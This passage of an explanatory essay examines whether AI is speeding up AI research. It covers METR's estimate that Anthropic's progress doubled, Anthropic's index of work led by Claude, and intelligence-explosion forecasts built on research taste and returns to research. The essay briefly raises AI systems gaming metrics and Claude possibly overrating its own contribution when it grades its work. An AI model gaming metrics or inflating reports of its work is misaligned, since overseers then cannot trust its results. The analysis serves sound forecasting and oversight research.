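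Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data is needed. AI companies could supply some of it by reporting how much each new model speeds up development of the next when compute stays the same.

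## Is AI already speeding up AI research inside the companies?

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. METR thinks AI is now the main cause. But its conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so AI may have sped up little beyond the checkable parts of research.

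### What METR could see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR published the assessment on 5 November, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

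Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it. They can examine the benchmark evidence more closely.

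### How METR got from benchmarks to 1.9

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. In simplified form, the statistical model behind such an index is:

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

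Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* controls how sharply scores rise with capability. If *a* is 1, a model with a capability of 3 scores 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and 12% on one with a difficulty of 5. A program estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from a table of scores. Two models don't need scores on exactly the same benchmarks, as long as enough benchmarks overlap.

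METR calculated that AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the recent rate at about 29 points a year. Together, these figures imply an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

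These assumptions determine how much added capability a given rise in a score represents. Under the formula above, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark takes about three-quarters as much added capability as going from 50% to 73%. If task difficulties were spread evenly instead, the first gain would take only about a fifth as much as the second. Recent models have high scores on many benchmarks, so the choice of assumption can make recent progress look faster or slower.

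When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The ratio is sensitive to the earlier trend. If scores had really been rising by 20 points a year instead of 15, the same recent progress would give a ratio of 1.45.

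METR's overall judgment of "around twice" also rests on the redacted evidence. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and the team wasn't unanimous. The evidence that progress on benchmarks has sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much it has sped up.

### A jump, a late arrival or a lasting change?

A one-time jump can look like acceleration. If AECI usually rose by 15 points a year but gained an extra 10 when Anthropic introduced a larger kind of model, it would rise by 25 points that year, or 1.7 times the usual rate, and by 15 again the next year.

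Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a one-time jump at Claude Mythos could explain the data from public models alone. Unreleased models make this explanation less likely because they continue the steeper trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay combined the two explanations, fitting a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This fit the data quite well, but so will several other curves, because there are so few models and the uncertainties are so large.

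nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic's speedup might just be the result of starting large-scale RL later.

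Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. RL on checkable tasks can therefore make benchmark scores rise faster without any AI system doing research. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation must also account for a delay of at least eight months after that release.

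If a new training method raised the rate of progress once, AECI should keep rising in a straight line, or flatten as the gains from that method run out. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, AECI should rise faster and faster, at least until some other input to research becomes scarce. One year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

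METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic's progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it, which is a large effect but smaller than the headline figure.

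Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One, quoted by Brinsa, said that some experiments were never run because the programming alone could take two days, but that researchers with AI now test many more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it didn't involve AI. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI are also redacted. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

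In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's use of staff surveys, objecting to the small sample and the framing of the questions, among other things.

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, we should expect a large speed-up for researchers. Better models come from more training compute and better methods. If methods used to supply 60% of progress and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, so making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four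 to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because improvements get harder to find as progress speeds up.

That is close to the 12 in the polls, but the agreement is weak support because many different assumptions would produce it. Amdahl's law can also produce the same pair of numbers. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. The 45% could include waiting for experiments, choosing directions and everything else that is hard to check.

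### The August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

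METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic still said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

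METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. They disagree over a small difference on a very imprecise scale. Reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company is above or below the threshold of two.

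### How much of the work does Claude lead?

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that the company estimates Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their compute, and how well people oversee AI agents.

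The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work in each category, and a separate copy of Claude then rated the category from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full AI autonomy). At AL4, AI does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

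In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work was fully autonomous. Some of the growth may come from the scale, because a modest improvement can move many tasks from "AI collaborates" to "AI leads" at once if they were all close to the boundary. Claude also rated its own contribution, and if it overestimates its role in one kind of task, it may do so consistently.

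For verifiability, the total matters less than which tasks it includes. If setting research direction is 5% of the work, in line with Anthropic's single-digit estimate, the index could rise from 26% to 95% without Claude ever setting a direction.

OpenAI makes this distinction more openly in its account of its own research, where people still set priorities and decide what to scale up. dprkay notes that, in a graph OpenAI published, AI use per researcher seems to have doubled between 10 July and 15 August. Among the heaviest users it reached about $7,500 a day, possibly at list prices far above OpenAI's costs. This shows that researchers find agents worth using, but it doesn't measure their research output.

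### Why a benchmark can't settle it

Both sides would have predicted METR's result. If AI research is a verifiable domain, AI would speed up most of it, and benchmark scores would rise faster. Companies would still get higher benchmark scores if only the engineering and tuning were checkable and AI had done nothing for the choice of direction, because they would run more experiments and improve whatever their tests measure.

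Benchmarks are particularly bad at separating the two cases because they consist of tasks with clear answers. AI agents are best at raising scores on such tasks, and RL improves performance on them most. If models were falling behind on open-ended work, AECI would hardly reflect it. Lorica (2026) similarly notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex work.

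The result does count against the view that human judgment limits research so tightly that faster engineering makes no difference, since AI could not then have doubled the rate of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the strictest kind of compute bottleneck is also ruled out, because progress sped up although compute didn't grow any faster. He adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that some of the recent speed-up came from RL making progress easier rather than from extra research effort. His argument, like METR's estimate, depends on AI being responsible for much of the acceleration.

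Faster experiments can also make judgment less important. A researcher who has time to test ten ideas a month and is right about one in ten finds one improvement. With agents, the same researcher might test 40 ideas, choose them less carefully so that only one in 20 works, and still find two improvements. This only works for ideas that a quick experiment can test, but those may be a large share of the ideas that matter to a company.

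### What evidence would distinguish the two?

Better evidence would compare checkable work with work that needs judgment, instead of adding everything together.

| Evidence | If only checkable work has sped up | If AI judgment has improved as well |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on tasks that experts have to grade | Much slower than progress on AECI | About as fast |
| Anthropic's automation index, by kind of work | Claude leads engineering but rarely chooses directions | Claude leads in both |
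| Projects chosen by AI and by researchers, with equal compute | Researchers' projects gain more | The gains are similar |
| Performance in customers' open-ended work | Falls further behind benchmark scores | Keeps pace with them |

METR's judgment tasks begin to address the first of these, though Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Expert grades are slow to collect, and experts disagree.

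Comparing projects would be the most direct test. A company could have both Claude and its researchers propose projects, choose at random which ones to carry out, and give each the same compute and the same agents. If the outcomes varied by about as much as the difference the company wanted to detect, it would need 16 projects in each group, by the formula used earlier for training runs. That is feasible for projects that take a week, but not for research programmes that take a year and a large part of the budget, where judgment probably matters most.

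Breaking down the automation index by category would take much less work, because Anthropic has already rated every category. The company plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own risk staff's, and to have them monitor such measurements. The evaluators could report to what extent Claude leads the work of choosing experiments and setting priorities, as opposed to writing code, without revealing anything about how Anthropic trains its models.

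## How much do intelligence-explosion forecasts depend on verifiability?

The main forecasts of an intelligence explosion don't include verifiability as a parameter, but they depend on it indirectly, through an assumption about how fast AI's research taste improves. In one recent model, changing this assumption for the part of taste that is hardest to verify moves the predicted arrival of AI that matches top experts in nearly every field by 20 months.

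### Milestones and research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, simulates how AI might take over AI research. Three of its milestones matter most here:

- **Automated coder:** an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** an automated coder whose research taste also matches that of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
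- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this means that it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation.

Automating the coding lets a company run experiments faster, but once chips are the limit, better coding matters less and less, and most of the acceleration has to come from taste. The model defines taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment and measures it in standard deviations among human researchers. A researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a level about one in a thousand reach, gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies that value by about 1.5.

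In the model, AI taste rises steadily as training compute grows and software improves. The AI Futures Project estimated the rate from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This is a reasonable starting point, but it draws only on skills that people can measure, so the estimate may describe checkable skills better than the rest of taste. The group also says that many of the model's other parameters are intuitive guesses.

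### The November 2026 update

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecast when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating coding uplift, which is how many times as fast AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that it would be 20 for the automated coder, and that the part above 1 doubled every five months. That part would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. After weighing other evidence, the three forecasters had medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

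In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, to arrive in 2027. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the group's most aggressive August forecast, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

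The update uses several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
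| Keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent, and all of them assume that judgment keeps pace with the rest of research.

The last method is the most exposed to this problem. In the typical simulation that survives the filter, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Better taste is one of the few ways the model can produce such a large speed-up, so the filter tends to keep simulations in which AI has good taste, whether or not taste was the real cause of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion about why their earlier model had been wrong. They also found that the predicted date moves later if the simulations must match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

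The figure of 1.7 is open to dispute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR didn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. In one model Tadepalli uses, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

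Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that employees report. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, the same model implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, far below seven, though it probably understates the total effect because GPT-5.2 was already useful.

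### Splitting taste into transfer and validity

Ron Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, modified the AI Futures model to separate the parts of taste that are easy to check from those that are hard to check. In this version, a laboratory tests ideas in small experiments, runs the best one at large scale, and gets some amount of real value from it, such as a better or more innovative model. Transfer governs the large-scale run, and validity governs the real value gained from it. Validity is the degree to which a gain on the measured quantity is a gain in what the research was for.

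Suppose an idea raises a small model's score by 10 points, transfer is 80% and validity is 50%. The large model then gains 8 points on the metric, of which 4 are real. Perfect transfer would raise the real gain only to 5 points, while perfect validity would raise it to 8.

Bodkin expects validity to be much harder for an AI to learn than transfer. An AI can practise predicting transfer, but learning about validity depends on a company noticing when an AI has gamed a metric and testing its models in real applications. In the baseline, taste for transfer therefore improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures model, while taste for validity improves by 0.5.

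| Improvement in validity per year of progress | TED-AI arrives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 |
| 3 standard deviations | June 2027 |

Only the rate for validity differs between the two rows, so it accounts for the whole 20-month difference. If a standard deviation is worth as much here as in the original model, the higher rate multiplies the value of an experiment by about 3.5 in a year, and the lower rate by about 1.2. At the higher rate, an AI with a median researcher's taste would match the best researcher in a thousand in about one year, compared with about six years at the lower rate.

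Those years measure progress at the 2025 pace of research, so a calendar year in which research runs three times as fast counts as three. This is why making validity improve six times as slowly delays TED-AI by less than two years. The delay therefore depends on the rest of research speeding up as predicted. One assumption in the model, for example, is that compute keeps growing by about 180% a year.

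### How little data there is on validity

The rate of 3 comes from AI's progress on other skills and the rate of 0.5 from an argument about which tasks are hard to supervise, so neither is a measurement of validity.

*TasteVal* comes closest to measuring a trend in taste. Besides the prediction test described earlier, it measures how well a model chooses and interprets experiments on eight unpublished research problems. The model being tested decides what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries it out with up to 40 hours on an H100. The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that reaches the best expert's result with half the experimental compute scores 2.

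Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. This is better evidence of good AI judgment than the tests of research proposals, because the experiments were actually run. The comparison with people is also fairly demanding, since the baseline for each problem was the best attempt among those of at least two experts.

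The trend is much less clear. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, or 16-fold a year. Their final scores on the same problems have doubled only every 14.6 months, or 1.8-fold a year, with no sign of acceleration. Both can be true because, when extra compute raises scores only slowly, a slightly higher score is equivalent to a lot of extra compute. Using the multiplier as the value of an experiment in the AI Futures model would imply that taste improves by about 6.6 standard deviations a year, while using the final score would imply about 1.4. The same experiments can therefore support a rate of improvement that is twice the model's or half of it.

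Neither figure is much evidence about validity, because the people who built the benchmark had already chosen the problems and the scoring. Baig and colleagues came closer to testing validity when they asked models to judge research proposals, and the best model did worse than people. But one round of results isn't enough to calculate a rate of improvement, and a model that agrees with researchers isn't necessarily right.

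A company could measure validity more directly. It could collect past changes that raised a benchmark score and record which also improved results for customers. It could then ask each new model to identify the changes that helped customers, without showing it the outcomes. Even a few dozen cases would provide more evidence than is now available for choosing between 0.5 and 3.

### The returns parameter

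Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion leaves out taste and relates the amount of research to the progress it produces. Its key parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research input doubles. Software efficiency is how much a company's AI can do with a fixed amount of hardware.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the rate of research. If *r* is 2, the next doubling requires the total input to grow only 1.41 times, while research goes twice as fast. It therefore takes 0.71 times as long as the previous one. In general:

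**time for a doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/r − 1)**

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last until progress approaches some physical limit. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

The objection is that estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, even within the AI Futures Project's own work. Its *AI 2027* forecast used 1.56 and 2.77, derived crudely from a guess about how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next. In the median case of its newer model, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.79. The table shows what these values imply if the first doubling takes six months.

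| *r* | Where the value comes from | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | Median case of the 2025 model, taste only | 45 months | 160 months |
| 1 | Threshold | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.56 | *AI 2027*, lower value | 19 months | 25 months |
| 2.77 | *AI 2027*, higher value | 15 months | 17 months |

The forecast covers more than the median case. In 38% of the newer model's simulations, successive doublings get faster, and in practice growing compute and better coding also speed up progress. But we can't use a parameter to determine whether there will be an explosion if it can mean either ten doublings in a year and a half or ten in 13 years.

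Verifiability also affects *r*, because people estimate software efficiency from quantities they can measure, such as the compute needed to reach a given loss. Suppose the measured *r* is 1.2, but only 80% of each measured doubling makes the AI better at research. The real *r* is then 0.96, which is too low to sustain an explosion, so even a moderately flawed measure could change the forecast.

Davidson, who works on these models at Forethought, thinks METR's findings make an intelligence explosion moderately more likely. He splits the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He now considers the first stage much stronger than he used to and the other two slightly stronger. His main doubt is still the compute bottleneck in the second stage, which could cap progress at several times today's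 pace. He concludes that "it could still go either way".

### Does an explosion require verifiable research?

Superintelligence may not require checkable AI research, even though Patel's argument starts from it. An intelligence explosion requires a way to tell real progress from apparent progress, and that way must speed up along with the research. Automatic checks are one possibility, but people could also supply the judgment, AI could learn it from checkable work, or a company could try to replace it with a very large number of experiments.

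### People supply the judgment

By Amdahl's law, if 10% of the work stays at human speed, research as a whole can speed up at most tenfold, which rules out an explosion for as long as people do that 10%. If AI did the other 90% a hundred times as fast, research would go only 9.2 times as fast.

The calculation generously assumes that people who used to write code can now spend all their time on judgment and do it as well as anyone. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises this kind of bottleneck as an objection to the *AI 2027* forecast.

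The AI Futures model has no such bottleneck because it multiplies taste by the number of experiments, so poor taste makes each experiment less valuable but never delays the next one. If taste stayed at the level of a median person and the number of useful experiments grew a hundredfold, research effort would also grow a hundredfold, compared with at most tenfold in the calculation above. Which model is more suitable depends on how often a person has to step in. In Karpathy's autoresearch, one setup was enough for 700 experiments, which fits the multiplying model. The two NeurIPS questions fit the bottleneck model better, because somebody with good judgment had to step in each time an idea failed.

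Even a tenfold speed-up could lead to an explosion later. If people working at today's pace would take ten years to find a training method that gives AI good judgment, with the speed-up they would find it in one, and the bottleneck would disappear. Human judgment can therefore be enough to start the process, provided that such a method exists and doesn't require years of real-world testing.

### Judgment carries over from checkable training

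In the AI Futures model, taste rises with general progress and doesn't require a separate source of feedback. This effectively assumes that judgment carries over from training on checkable tasks. If that is right, only part of AI R&D has to be checkable. The result for Opus 5.5 in *TasteVal* supports the assumption for designing experiments on a fixed problem. But some of the best agents judged proposals with close to chance accuracy, which is evidence against it for choosing the problem.

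A second kind of carry-over is needed for a superhuman researcher to lead to TED-AI. Tadepalli observes that people who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate its own research but doubt this further step, because AI would need data from other fields. METR's findings provide no evidence about this step, although they are the main basis for the group's forecast of TED-AI.

The models provide little evidence about this step. The AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough, and one of its forecasters notes that the model implicitly assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* includes an estimate for a later stage, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at every cognitive task. It estimates that this stage is about half as large as the jump from a superhuman researcher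 to a superintelligent one. The reason given is that many research skills would carry over to other fields, which no experiment has tested.

### More experiments instead of better judgment

Compute can make up for poor taste to some extent. *TasteVal* defines taste so that a model with a third of an expert's taste needs three times the experimental compute to reach the same result. If a company's compute grows by 180% a year, it triples in about 13 months. A laboratory with enough chips might therefore not need AI with exceptional taste.

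The returns to running more experiments fall quickly, though. In the earlier example, the best of 100 perfectly measured ideas was on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 10,000 would be 3.9 above it, so a hundred times as many experiments improves the best idea by only about half. A researcher whose ideas were 1.3 standard deviations better on average would get the same improvement from the original 100. Extra experiments help even less when some ideas work only in large models.

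Running more experiments also doesn't improve validity if they all use the same metric. A larger search can even make the result worse, as in the earlier example of the rare scoring error. A company can add other metrics or test its models with customers, but somebody has to decide which results count, and faster research doesn't make customers respond faster.
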